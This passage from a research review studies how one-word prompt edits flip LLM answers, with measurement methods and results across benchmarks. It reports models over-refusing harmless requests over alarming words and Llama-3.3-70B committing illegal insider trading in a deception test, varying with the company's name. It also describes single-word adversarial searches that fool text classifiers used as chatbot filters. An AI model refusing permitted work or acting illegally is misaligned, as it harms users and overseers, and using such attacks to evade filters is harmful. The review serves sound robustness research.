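Setting the temperature to 0 removes much, but not all, of the randomness. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) ran a college mathematics test 20 times at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, and the accuracy still varied. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) found the same for code. In Larsen's study, 5–12% of the harmful requests, depending on the model, got different labels across five runs at temperature 0. Rounding differences in parallel computation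 and the judge's own inconsistency are likely causes. Some models do not offer the setting, including GPT-5, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025).

Temperature 0 also hides the size of a change, since even a small shift in probability can change the answer in every run. If users will receive sampled responses, the test should sample at the same temperature.

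There is less need for repeated runs when the model's probabilities are available. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) compares the probabilities of the answer options directly, which also detects changes too small to cause a flip, such as a fall from 0.95 to 0.85. However, the most probable option letter is not always the answer the model would give in writing.

### A full example: *The Illusion of Robustness*

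In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues published the most careful study of this kind. They put thousands of meaningless words in front of the question without editing the question itself, so their results are not one-word flip rates, but their method is useful here.

The added words are random strings of three to eight letters, such as "grfogdm", excluding any that resemble common English. Each of ten contexts contains 10,000 tokens of these strings. Eight models answered up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (many subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). Each model answered every question 20 times without context and 20 times with it, twice with each context, at temperature 1. The models used no reasoning, or as little as their settings allowed.

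Let sᵢ₀ be the probability of a right answer to question i without context, and sᵢⱼ the probability with context j. With M contexts, the average change for the question is

Δᵢ = (1/M) Σⱼ sᵢⱼ − sᵢ₀

Instability (INS) is the average size of the change over all N questions, whichever direction it takes:

INS = (1/N) Σᵢ |Δᵢ|

Worst-tail Degradation (WTD) is the average fall among the worst-affected K% of the questions. Zhang and colleagues use K = 10. If m is the number of questions in that tail and Δ₍₁₎ is the largest fall, then

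WTD = −(1/m) (Δ₍₁₎ + Δ₍₂₎ + … + Δ₍ₘ₎)

Chance makes both measures positive even if the context has no effect, because positive and negative changes cannot cancel in INS and WTD uses the questions that happened to come out worst. Zhang and colleagues estimate this noise floor with a bootstrap. They randomly draw groups from the runs without context, one to stand in for the baseline and ten for the contexts, and compute INS and WTD on them. They repeat this 1,000 times and subtract the average results from the observed values. For gpt-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, the observed INS was 6.7 points and the noise floor was 2.1, which leaves 4.6.

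Each cell in the table gives the change in average accuracy, then INS, then WTD, all in percentage points. The noise floor is already subtracted from INS and WTD.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | Humanity's Last Exam | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | +0.3 / 2.4 / 10.0 | +0.6 / 4.9 / 12.2 | 0.0 / 1.4 / 4.3 | −0.9 / 2.4 / 11.0 |
| gpt-5.4 | −2.1 / 4.6 / 26.2 | −0.8 / 6.2 / 21.7 | −1.5 / 3.1 / 18.8 | +0.4 / 2.3 / 7.4 |
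| gpt-4.1 | 0.0 / 4.3 / 19.7 | −0.9 / 5.6 / 22.7 | −0.2 / 1.0 / 5.4 | −0.7 / 3.1 / 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 / 4.8 / 15.9 | −0.2 / 3.0 / 7.7 | −0.2 / 1.2 / 4.2 | −5.9 / 6.9 / 27.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | +0.1 / 5.4 / 21.4 | +0.6 / 6.6 / 22.7 | −1.1 / 2.5 / 15.6 | −0.4 / 4.7 / 20.7 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | −3.6 / 8.3 / 47.3 | −3.0 / 11.3 / 53.2 | 0.0 / 2.7 / 12.2 | −1.8 / 9.6 / 51.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −0.6 / 3.6 / 15.3 | −2.1 / 1.2 / 8.5 | −0.2 / 0.8 / 3.3 | −0.5 / 1.8 / 9.2 |
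| gemini-3.1-flash-lite | +2.3 / 5.9 / 17.6 | +8.5 / 13.6 / 21.5 | +0.7 / 3.1 / 10.6 | −2.0 / 7.0 / 34.4 |

In most cells, average accuracy barely moved because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. Grok 4.20's accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose by only 0.1 points, but its accuracy on individual questions changed by an average of 5.4 points in either direction, and the worst tenth fell by 21.4 points. The most improved tenth and the most degraded tenth of questions accounted for 88% of this movement. For example, gpt-5.4 correctly said that Liverpool came second in its 2018–19 Champions League group, but said Napoli when pseudo-words preceded the question. On another question, it wrongly picked Z as a vowel without the pseudo-words and correctly picked E with them.

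The correction for noise is imperfect. For gpt-oss-120b on GPQA, INS is 1.2 although average accuracy fell by 2.1. Both figures cannot be exact, because the average size of the changes must be at least as large as the size of the average change. Subtracting the full floor probably removes too much when the context has a real effect. To check WTD, Zhang and colleagues selected the worst questions with half of the runs and measured the fall with the other half. This gave a higher value in 31 of the 32 cases.

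The affected questions hardly overlapped between models. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. Two models' lists of their 50 most degraded questions shared about eight questions, compared with about five expected by chance. The changes were fairly repeatable within each model, with an average correlation of 0.73 between one half of the runs and the other, so noise does not explain the low overlap. If one-word edits behave the same way, a list of fragile questions from one model will be of little use for testing another.

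A model's uncertainty about a question predicted how much its accuracy would change but not whether it would rise or fall. Zhang and colleagues measured uncertainty as s(1 − s), where s is the share of right answers without context. For gpt-5.4, the rank correlation between uncertainty and the squared change (on a log-odds scale) was 0.66 when both were measured on the same runs, partly because of shared noise, and 0.21 when they were measured on separate runs. The correlation between uncertainty and the direction of the change was close to zero. Accuracy was no more likely to change on questions that other models flagged as ambiguous than on the rest.

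Even ten tokens of pseudo-words, which is closer to the scale of a one-word edit, caused some instability. But for gpt-5.4, the changes after 10 tokens had a correlation of only 0.08 with the changes after 10,000, so results from long contexts barely help predict which questions a short one will affect. Zhang and colleagues found that asking gpt-4.1 to think step by step helped, lowering its INS on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3.

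For one-word edits, the method needs to change so that each edit has its own Δ and set of runs. Δᵢ averages over all the contexts, so if one typo helps on a question and another hurts, the two effects cancel out.

### A procedure for one-word edits

Evaluators should settle the scoring rule, the judge and the temperature before the first run. They should hide from the judge which version of the prompt produced each response, and have it grade some responses twice to check whether its grades are consistent.

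A few runs of each version are enough to find pairs of prompts whose responses may differ. Each of these pairs should then get at least 20 new runs per version, and only the new runs should be used to decide whether the response has flipped. The first runs are biased, because a pair is more likely to be selected if chance exaggerated its difference.

Evaluators should run the original prompt as many times as the edited one and use the same judge to score both sets of responses. Adding a neutral edit of similar size as a control can also change the conclusion. When Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time, so the result was not evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender. They then repeated an earlier study of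 patient demographics and writing style with matched paraphrases as a control, and only 5 of 120 tests were significant.

For a single pair of prompts, a permutation test shows whether the difference could be due to chance. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, pool the responses to both versions, shuffle them into two new groups many times and count how often the groups differ at least as much as the real ones. With B shuffles, the p-value is

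p = (1 + count) / (1 + B)

The test compares responses by their text embeddings, but it also works when each response is simply marked right or wrong. In that case, Fisher's exact test gives the result without shuffling. If the model is right in 18 of 20 runs before the edit and 11 of 20 after it, p is 0.03. If the model is right in all 20 runs before the edit, it must be wrong in at least 5 of the 20 runs after it for p to be below 0.05.

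Testing many pairs requires a stricter threshold. Among 500 harmless pairs, a threshold of 0.05 could produce up to 25 false alarms. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by 500. If the model always answered the original question correctly, it must then answer the edited one incorrectly in at least 12 of 20 runs to count as a flip. Twenty runs can therefore confirm only large changes on a single question, though they are enough to measure an average over many.

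A test of the average change should subtract, for each question, the change in the control from the change after the edit. Resampling the questions at random, keeping all runs of a question together, then gives a confidence interval. More runs reduce the noise from sampling responses, but only more questions reduce the noise from the choice of questions. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) finds that sampling responses is usually the larger source of noise when two models answer the same questions. On a benchmark of 164 programming problems, comparing the models problem by problem and averaging repeated runs reduced the smallest detectable difference from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4. The same approach suits two versions of a prompt. Romanou and colleagues split the variance in more detail.

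The results should give the flip rate beside the rates for the unedited control and the matched meaning-changing edits. They should separate flips from right to wrong, from wrong to right, and from one wrong answer to another. They should also give the change in accuracy, the drop in accuracy on the worst tenth of the questions, the number of runs, and the number of edits, including those that changed nothing.

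## How often current models flip, and how often they miss a change that matters

Published flip rates range from under 1% to nearly 40%, partly because studies change very different amounts of text. Two studies mostly edit a single word. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) made small edits of 17 linguistic types, and *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) replaced one word in harmless requests that models tend to refuse. The large studies of knowledge tests changed many words at once, so they probably overstate how often a one-word edit would flip a response.

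| Source | Models | Items | Text that each edit changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kostić and colleagues | 23, from 0.3 to 235 billion parameters | 15,858 knowledge questions, 1,000 reading questions, 135 clinical questions | Words throughout the item, often including the answer options |
| Romanou and colleagues | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models | Six multiple-choice benchmarks | Many words, about half of them in the case of typos |
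| Otmakhova and colleagues | GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and older models | About 100 per type of edit and task | Usually one word or letter, but the whole text for style and dialect |
| Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita | Eight open models of up to 27 billion parameters | About 350 harmless requests per model in the main test | One word |
| Ismailov and Asanova | Six leading models of mid-2025 | 50 programming exercises | One more word, or a tenth of the text for deletions, in each of up to ten rounds |

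### Knowledge and reading tests

Kostić and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B replace words with synonyms throughout MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.7 percentage points across the 23 models tested, and by 9.3 points for GPT-5-mini. Rearranging the sentences while keeping the words lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points. Synonyms lowered scores less on the other two tests. On SQuAD, which asks models to find answers in Wikipedia passages, the score for overlap with the reference answers fell by 3.4 points out of 100. On AMEGA, a set of clinical cases, the score fell by 1.25 points out of 50.

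The MMLU figure probably exaggerates how sensitive models are to synonyms, because some of the swaps removed information. One question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The right answer, "Hierarchy of needs", is the name of Maslow's theory. The edited version changes it to "Ladder of necessities", so a student who had learned the name would also lose the main clue. On SQuAD, Kostić and colleagues told the editing model to leave the answer in the passage unchanged, which may be one reason the loss was smaller.

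They also found that larger models lost more on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between the drop and the logarithm of model size. This looks mostly like a floor effect. The smallest models do little better than guessing, which would score 25%, so they have little accuracy to lose. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, scored 25.7% and lost 0.9 points. Size made little difference among models that can do the test. Qwen3-4B lost 9.7 points, and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters lost 9.4.

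Romanou and colleagues tested more kinds of edit in *Brittlebench*. The table shows how much accuracy four of their models lost, in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. GPT-5 ran at its lowest reasoning setting.

| Edit | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4.3 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Deleted function words | 4.6 | 8.3 | 5.1 | 7.0 |
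| Runs of extra spaces | 6.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Split words | 1.9 | 3.6 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| Merged words | 1.9 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Spaces around punctuation | 0.2 | 3.7 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

The two commercial models were no more robust than the open ones. In Romanou and colleagues' tests of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B, accuracy fell fairly steadily as the number of typos increased, so a single typo should lower accuracy much less than the table suggests. Their headline figure, a loss of about 21 percentage points, is the largest drop in their main multiple-choice results. It comes from putting five quotation marks before and after the prompt, without changing any words, which cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 43% to 22%.

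A single kind of edit changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. A ranking counts as changed even if only two neighbours swap places, and some of these models had similar scores. The rank correlation between the orders before and after the edit measures how far the models moved. One swap of neighbours among six models gives a correlation of 0.94. The average was 0.82 for typos and 0.63 for added line breaks, so the order usually changed by more than one swap. Kostić and colleagues found steadier rankings among their 23 models, which differ more in ability. After synonym swaps, the correlation with the original order, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.98 on MMLU, 0.93 on SQuAD and 0.89 on AMEGA.

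Another prominent result from *Brittlebench* is that rewording accounts for up to half of the variance in a model's performance. Let Y be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if not, D the question and P the version of the prompt. The variance then splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

The first part is large if some questions are consistently easy and others consistently hard, and the second is large if a model answers the same question correctly in some versions and incorrectly in others. Romanou and colleagues report that the second part made up about half of the total for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones.

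This share does not measure how many answers change. Suppose a model always answers 90% of the questions correctly and gets the other 10% right in half of the versions. Its accuracy is 0.95, so the total variance is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The unstable questions contribute 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, which is 53% of the total. A second model also has 10% unstable questions but always answers 60% correctly and 30% incorrectly. Its total variance is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275, so the share is 11%. The more accurate model looks about five times as brittle, although both have the same number of unstable questions. Each version was also run only once, so the share includes any variation between runs, and Romanou and colleagues call it an upper bound.

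### Which answers flip, and whether reasoning helps

Changes in accuracy hide some flips, because flips from wrong to right cancel out flips from right to wrong. Tran found this with confusable words, and it also happens when small models answer medical questions. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 Nano each changed about 19.5% of their answers after one type of edit. Qwen2.5-7B lost 6 points of accuracy and GPT-4.1 Nano lost 8, because more of GPT-4.1 Nano's flips were from right to wrong. Depending on the task, Llama 3.1 8B changed 5–11% of its answers and Mistral-7B changed 15–38%.

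Most harmful flips affect questions on which the model was already close to another answer. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models on edited French texts and divided the models' right answers into four equal groups by margin, the gap in probability between the top two options. The group with the smallest margins contained between 63% and 97% of the flips from right to wrong, depending on the model and the strength of the edit, compared with the 25% expected if flips were equally likely in every group.

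Letting the model reason before it answers raises accuracy, but small edits still lower it. Romanou and colleagues found that typos, deleted function words and extra spaces lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 2.8 points without step-by-step reasoning and by 2.4 points with it. Both drops are smaller than those in the table above, but this comparison left out questions where a program could not extract an answer, and it probably gave more weight to MMLU, which is large and fairly easy. In a smaller test by Zhu and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy on 100 school mathematics problems from 42% to 90%, but typos brought it down to 70%.

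### Edits sorted by linguistic type

The *FLUKE* study is more useful for one-word edits because it separates them from larger rewording. Otmakhova and colleagues had GPT-4o make the edits and discarded any that changed more text than intended. People then checked whether each item was still solvable and whether its correct answer had changed. The score is the share of items on which the model goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right, always judged against the correct answer for that version:

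U = (100/N) Σᵢ |mᵢ − oᵢ|

Here oᵢ is 1 if the model answers the original item correctly and 0 if not, and mᵢ is the same for the edited item. These are the scores for GPT-5 on three tasks, in percent:

| Edit | Working out whom a pronoun refers to | Following instructions | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 7.1 | 6.2 | 1.0 |
| Changed capital letters | 2.0 | 9.1 | 1.0 |
| Synonym or related expression | 10.0 | 7.1 | 2.0 |
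| Extra word joined by "and" or "or" | 5.2 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| Active to passive voice | 9.5 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Casual style | 14.0 | 9.0 | 4.0 |
| Negation | 22.4 | 23.0 | 7.0 |

The scores depend as much on the task as on the edit. A misspelling hardly ever changed the result of a mathematics problem, but it changed whether GPT-5 met every requirement of an instruction in 6% of cases. Some of that 6% is probably chance, because GPT-5's score on instructions was at least 5% for every type of edit and the formula does not subtract a noise floor. The sampling error is also large. With about 100 items per cell, a measured rate of 7% is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 14%.

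Rewriting a whole sentence in casual style did more damage than misspelling a word on all three tasks. However, changing a sentence to the passive voice, which also rearranges it, did no more damage than swapping in a synonym. Capital letters had a surprisingly large effect on instruction following because the models sometimes mistook capitals in the prompt for a requirement about capitals in the response. Capitals also mattered when models had to find names in a text.

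Adding "not" to a mathematics problem or an instruction usually changes the right response, so a negation score of 7% or 23% mostly measures models' failure to adapt. It also includes cases where the edit made an item harder or easier. On mathematics, the negation score was 9% for DeepSeek R1, 15% for both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and 18% for the largest Llama 3.1.

Larger versions of Llama 3.1 were much better at ignoring harmless edits but only slightly better at handling negation. Between the 8-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter versions, the score for misspellings in mathematics problems fell from 10% to 2% (lower is better), while the score for negation fell from 22% to 18%. Most of the improvement came by 70 billion parameters. Telling GPT-5 what kind of edit had been made did not consistently help.

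Tasks without a right answer are harder to assess. *PARSE* (Lacalamita, 2026) compared film recommendations and privacy ratings from three small or older models. It found that typos and dialect changed the responses more than grammatical rewrites, which had little effect.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Some models refuse a harmless request, such as a question about how to "kill" a frozen computer program, because it contains an alarming word. Researchers call this over-refusal. XSTest (2024) is a hand-written collection of such requests, and OR-Bench (2025) extended the idea to 80,000 prompts. These benchmarks show that over-refusal is common, but they don't measure how much a single word contributes to it.

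Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita took harmless OR-Bench prompts that a model refused and used hidden states to pick the word that seemed most responsible. They replaced that word with a synonym that had no harmful associations and collected ten responses to each version. The share of refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing an unimportant word in the same way changed the share by at most 2 points. This control matters because prompts selected for being refused would probably be refused less often on a second try even without an edit.

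The main test ranked alarming words separately for each model and used the least alarming synonym available as the replacement. Refusals fell by 5 points for Llama 3.2 3B, which seldom refused the original prompts, and by 29 points for Qwen3.5-27B, the largest of the eight models. The choice of synonym made little difference, since a random one from the list of suitable candidates still lowered refusals by 4 to 24 points.

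The researchers searched for the most influential word in prompts that models tend to refuse, so these figures don't show how often an ordinary synonym changes a refusal. The edits may also be less neutral than they look, because a synonym without harmful associations could make a request sound milder, and only two judge models, not people, checked the meaning. But the requests were harmless before and after the edit, so refusing either version was a mistake.

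When the added word is alarming, such as a slur or a sexual term, it is less clear that the response should stay the same. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita added one of ten alarming words to the end of prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused, and refusals rose by 37 points more than with neutral words. In nearly all of these refusals, the response treated the extra word as part of the request.

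### Reworded safety tests

Rewording can also change whether a model breaks the rules in a simulation. In a scenario that Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn designed to study deception, the model acts as a trading agent for a struggling company and receives an illegal tip about a merger. Llama-3.3-70B traded on the tip in 88% of runs when the company was called Phoenix Asset Management, but in only 43% when it was called Meridian Partners. With 300 runs per version, the 45-point gap is too large to be due to chance. The name has no bearing on whether the trade is legal, so this is almost a pure example of an unwanted flip, although the edit changes more than one word.

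DeepSeek-V3.1, a Mistral model and a Qwen model were also inconsistent across 36 versions of the scenario, some of them completely reworded. Wording changes generally had larger effects than changes to names or formatting. GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to trade illegally in every version. These refusals were correct, but they do not show that the models are insensitive to wording in general. A small edit may have made illegal trading more likely while leaving it very unlikely.

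Tests of several kinds of behaviour at once have given much less clear results. In 2026, researchers gave 14 models 26 kinds of variation on seven prompts, which tested for dishonesty, willingness to persuade people of harmful things, and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The same variation often made one model behave worse and another better. The researchers warned that their data were very noisy, unsurprisingly given only four runs per variation. If a model misbehaves half the time, its measured rate over four runs has a standard error of 25 percentage points.

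One fairly consistent effect was that presenting a situation as hypothetical made the models more sycophantic. The effect was larger in less capable models, though a few weak Llama models largely account for that difference. On the sycophancy prompts, almost all models' responses differed more between variations of a prompt than between repeated runs of the same prompt. Most variations altered whole sentences or the tone of the prompt, so they give little information about one-word edits.

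### Missed changes in programming exercises

Ismailov and Asanova looked for both kinds of error in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*. They made three kinds of edit to 50 LeetCode exercises:

- deleting words, a tenth at a time;
- replacing an ordinary word with obscure jargon, such as "characters" with "phonemes";
- swapping a word that matters, such as "max" for "min".

Each exercise went through up to ten rounds of each edit, and the models wrote 11,853 programs in total. All the programs ran against the tests for the original exercise.

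| Edit | Programs that still passed the old tests | The same, with the function name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted words | 85% | 65% |
| Jargon | 56% | 46% |
| Swapped words | 46% | 34% |

Deleting words had hardly any effect as long as the function kept its descriptive name. The models failed 8–15% of the exercises before any edit, so an 85% pass rate is close to their normal performance. According to the study's summary, this holds after 90% of the prompt is deleted, but the method section describes deleting a tenth of the remaining words in each round, which would leave about 35% (0.9¹⁰) after ten rounds. Either way, a person given the remaining fragments would probably ask what was missing. The models were instructed to return code, so they could not ask without breaking their instructions.

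After word swaps, 46% of programs passed, and these apparently solved the old exercise. The pass rate fell as swaps accumulated, to below 30% by the tenth round for most models, so it must have been above average in the early rounds. The share of missed changes may therefore be even higher for a single swap.

Other features of the study bias the results in the opposite direction. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the swaps and was told to make subtle changes, and nobody wrote new tests to confirm that the correct program had changed. Some programs may therefore have passed because they were right for both versions. The function name could also contradict the edit. If a description asks for the minimum but the function name still contains "max", a model that follows the name is not clearly wrong.

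Models that reason at length before answering did no better. With the function name hidden, they passed the old tests 1.6 points more often than the ordinary models after word swaps, a difference that was not statistically significant. After jargon edits, they passed 4 points more often, which was significant. Their written explanations often changed a lot even when the program did not, so an explanation that mentions the new word is poor evidence that the model took it into account.

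### Could the models be remembering the answers?

Memorisation could instead explain these missed changes. LeetCode exercises and their solutions are widely available online, so a model may recognise an exercise from a few words and reproduce the solution it saw in training. It would then miss the change from "max" to "min" in a well-known exercise, but might handle the same change correctly in a new one.

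The deletion results fit this explanation but do not prove it. It is hard to see how else a model could reconstruct a full specification from fragments, but a competent programmer who had never seen the exercise could guess the rest from a name such as countSegments.

Hiding the name lowered the pass rate for all three kinds of edit, and most of all for deletions. Ismailov and Asanova conclude that models adapt more readily without the name. That may be true of swaps, but deletions gave the model no new task to adapt to. Some of the additional failures after swaps could also be ordinary mistakes by a model with less information.

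Changing a number in a mathematics problem gives a cleaner test, because the old answer is then definitely wrong. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) ran this test on a small model, R1-Qwen-7B, with ten attempts per problem. At least one attempt gave the old answer on 31% of the English problems when the model answered without written reasoning, and on 25% when it could use its written reasoning. Some of these matches are probably coincidences, since answers to school problems are often small whole numbers and the model had ten chances to match the old one. Still, the rates are high enough to suggest that memorization contributes.

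A better test would make the same edits to newly written exercises that no model could have seen. If the missed changes almost disappeared, memorization would be the main cause. If they remained, the models would be overlooking words for some other reason, such as a bias toward common tasks over unusual ones. Knowing the cause would help predict where the errors occur, because memorization would mainly affect requests that closely resemble well-known material, while a general tendency to overlook words would affect requests of all kinds.

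### Reporting both errors together

An example with invented figures shows how misleading the flip rate on harmless edits can be without the rate on edits that matter:

| Share of responses | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Change when the same prompt runs again | 1% | 2% |
| Change after a harmless edit | 2% | 6% |
| Change after an edit that matters | 15% | 90% |
| Change to the correct new answer after an edit that matters | 10% | 80% |

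Model A is three times as reliable as Model B on harmless edits, but it misses 85% of the edits that matter, while Model B misses 10%. The last row is necessary because a changed response can still be wrong. Model B changes its response after 90% of the edits that matter and is correct after 80%, so after 10% of them its new response is wrong.

If a single number is necessary, one option is to subtract the harmless changes from the changes that matter:

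(share that change after edits that matter) − (share that change after harmless edits)

This gives 13 points for Model A and 84 for Model B. A model scores 0 if it never changes its response (0 − 0) or if it changes it after every edit (100 − 100). The formula treats both errors as equally serious, but they often aren't. In a program that reads prescriptions, overlooking "not" could be far more dangerous than giving an inconsistent answer after a typo. Reports should therefore include both rates next to the combined score.

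None of the five studies in the first table provides all of these figures. Kostić and colleagues, Romanou and colleagues, and Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita tested edits meant to leave the correct response unchanged. Ismailov and Asanova included edits that matter, but had no matching harmless edits to the same words and could not check whether the new programs were correct. The *FLUKE* results come closest to providing all the figures, although their score for negation combines several kinds of error.

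They also give a real example of how a second rate can change a comparison. On mathematics problems, misspellings changed the result for 0% of items with Claude 3.5 and 1% with GPT-5, so the two models look equally reliable. After negation, the rates were 15% and 7%. Only the negation comparison gives any reason to prefer GPT-5, and with only about 100 items, even that gap could be due to chance.

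## Finding the single word that flips a response

Most of the flip rates above are averages over edits that a rule or a model produced. Even when the average is low, one word may still flip the response every time. The average flip rate is the chance that a random allowed edit flips the response to a random prompt. The worst-case flip rate is the share of prompts for which at least one allowed edit flips the response.

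Suppose every prompt has 600 allowed edits, and 1% of all edits cause a flip. If the flips fall independently, the probability that no edit flips a given prompt is 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or 0.2%, so the worst-case rate (the share of prompts that at least one edit flips) is 99.8%. If all the flips fall on a few prompts that any edit would flip, the worst-case rate is 1%. The average flip rate is 1% in both cases. The worst-case rate also rises with the number of allowed edits.

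Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, defines a measure for generative models that combines the two. Let D(x, x′) be the average difference between the model's next-token probabilities after prompts x and x′, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The local sensitivity of x is the largest D that a minimal edit can cause, such as inserting, deleting or replacing one token. Robustness is then

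R = 1 − (average over prompts x of the largest D(x, x′))

This takes the worst edit for each prompt but averages over prompts. If R is 0.98, the average local sensitivity is 0.02, so at most a tenth of the prompts can have a local sensitivity of 0.2 or more.

*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) replaced 5% or 30% of the tokens in a text and found that tokens chosen to do harm changed the output more than random tokens at the same positions. This was true for all six models tested.

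### The cost of trying every edit

A 30-word prompt with 20 substitutes per word has 600 edited versions. Running each version 20 times takes 12,000 generations. With only one run each, a model that gives its usual answer 95% of the time would appear to flip on about 30 of the versions by chance.

Most search methods, such as TextFooler, therefore rank the words first, for example by deleting each one in turn and measuring how much the probability of the original answer falls. They then try substitutes only for the top-ranked words. For the 30-word prompt, 30 deletions plus 20 substitutes for each of the top three words make 90 edits instead of 600. With access to the model's internals, a search method can use gradients to rank the words with less computation.

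The ranking can miss flips because deleting a minor word may leave the answer unchanged even when replacing it would change the answer. So a search that finds no flip is only weak evidence that none exists.

### The MIT study of single words

Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, tried every word in the vocabulary at every position, which is feasible for a small text classifier. Companies use such classifiers as filters for language models. Chandler (2025), in *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text*, gives the example of a bank that checks whether its chatbot is about to give financial advice.

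The study began with the observation that CLARE, an existing attack that may change several words, changed only one in 66% of its successes on film reviews. The same words also kept recurring. For example, inserting "online" repeatedly made a classifier label business news as technology news.

The study defines two measures on the sentences that the classifier labels correctly. Let Aᵢⱼ be 1 if word j can make the label of sentence i wrong by replacing some word in it, and 0 if it fails at every position. With n sentences and V words in the vocabulary,

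κ(wⱼ) = (1/n) Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ

ρ = (1/nV) Σᵢ Σⱼ (1 − Aᵢⱼ)

Kappa (κ) is the share of sentences that a word can flip, and is unrelated to Cohen's kappa. Rho (ρ) is the share of sentence-word pairs without a flip, so it equals 1 minus the average κ. If a vocabulary had three words that flip 50%, 10% and 0% of the sentences, the average κ would be 20% and ρ would be 80%.

The exhaustive search used BERT classifiers with a vocabulary of about 30,000 words. It took 197 GPU hours for news items and 115 for film reviews. Rho was 90.9% for news and 83.8% for reviews. Even at 90.9%, about 2,700 different words could flip the average news item. 95% of the vocabulary could flip at least 6.5% of the news items and 12.4% of the reviews. The most powerful 0.1%, about 30 words, could flip up to 38.7% of the news items and 49.4% of the reviews.

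Chandler reports that these 30 words account for almost half of all flips, but that cannot be true of the exhaustive search. Thousands of other words can also flip each review, so these 30 would cause less than 1% of the flips even if each one flipped every review.

Neither measure considers meaning. Replacing "brilliant" with "dreadful" in a film review ought to change the label, yet it raises κ and lowers ρ. The attack built on these measures is stricter. It tries the 50 words with the highest κ at every position and picks a result that is fluent and similar to the original. The attack succeeds only if the text embeddings of the two versions have a cosine similarity above 0.8. These are the results for BERT, with ρ estimated by a faster search that misses some flips:

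| Texts | Average length in words | ρ | Sentences flipped by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 43 | 91.5% | 82.7% |
| Film reviews | 32 | 86.4% | 93.5% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 20 | 74.7% | 82.1% |
| Hate speech | 23 | 72.6% | 92.1% |

A high ρ offers little protection, because an attacker needs only one word that flips the response. The first set of film reviews has a higher ρ than SST-2, but the attack succeeded on it more often.

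Human annotators judged that the correct label stayed the same in 87% of the altered news items and 93% of the altered reviews in the first set, so some of the successful attacks did not cause errors. If the samples they judged were typical, the attack caused an unwanted flip in about 72% of the news items and 87% of the reviews. The annotators rated the fluency of the altered sentences at only about 3.4 out of 5, so many of them are probably not sentences a user would write. Xu and colleagues also used such flips to retrain the classifiers, a method they call SP-Defense.

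### Treating words as slot machines

The faster search needs the classifier's gradients, which the owner of a closed model does not provide. *SMAB* (Pandey, Vashistha and colleagues, 2025) estimates the influence of words from the classifier's predictions alone, without its weights or correct labels.

The method treats the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces slot machines, called arms, with unknown payouts. On each pull, the gambler can try an unfamiliar arm or return to the one that has paid best so far. A common strategy, Thompson sampling, draws a plausible payout for every arm and pulls the arm with the highest draw. This favors promising arms while still testing uncertain ones.

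In SMAB, each word in a dataset is an arm. To pull it, the program replaces the word in the sentences that contain it, using substitutes from a model that predicts hidden words. The pull pays 1 if the classifier changes its label for at least one sentence, and 0 otherwise. After N earlier pulls with an average payout G, a new payout L changes the estimate to

G′ = (N·G + L) / (N + 1)

A word with an estimate of 0.5 after four pulls moves to 0.6 if the fifth flips the response. This rule probably favours common words, since a word that occurs in many sentences has more chances to flip one of them.

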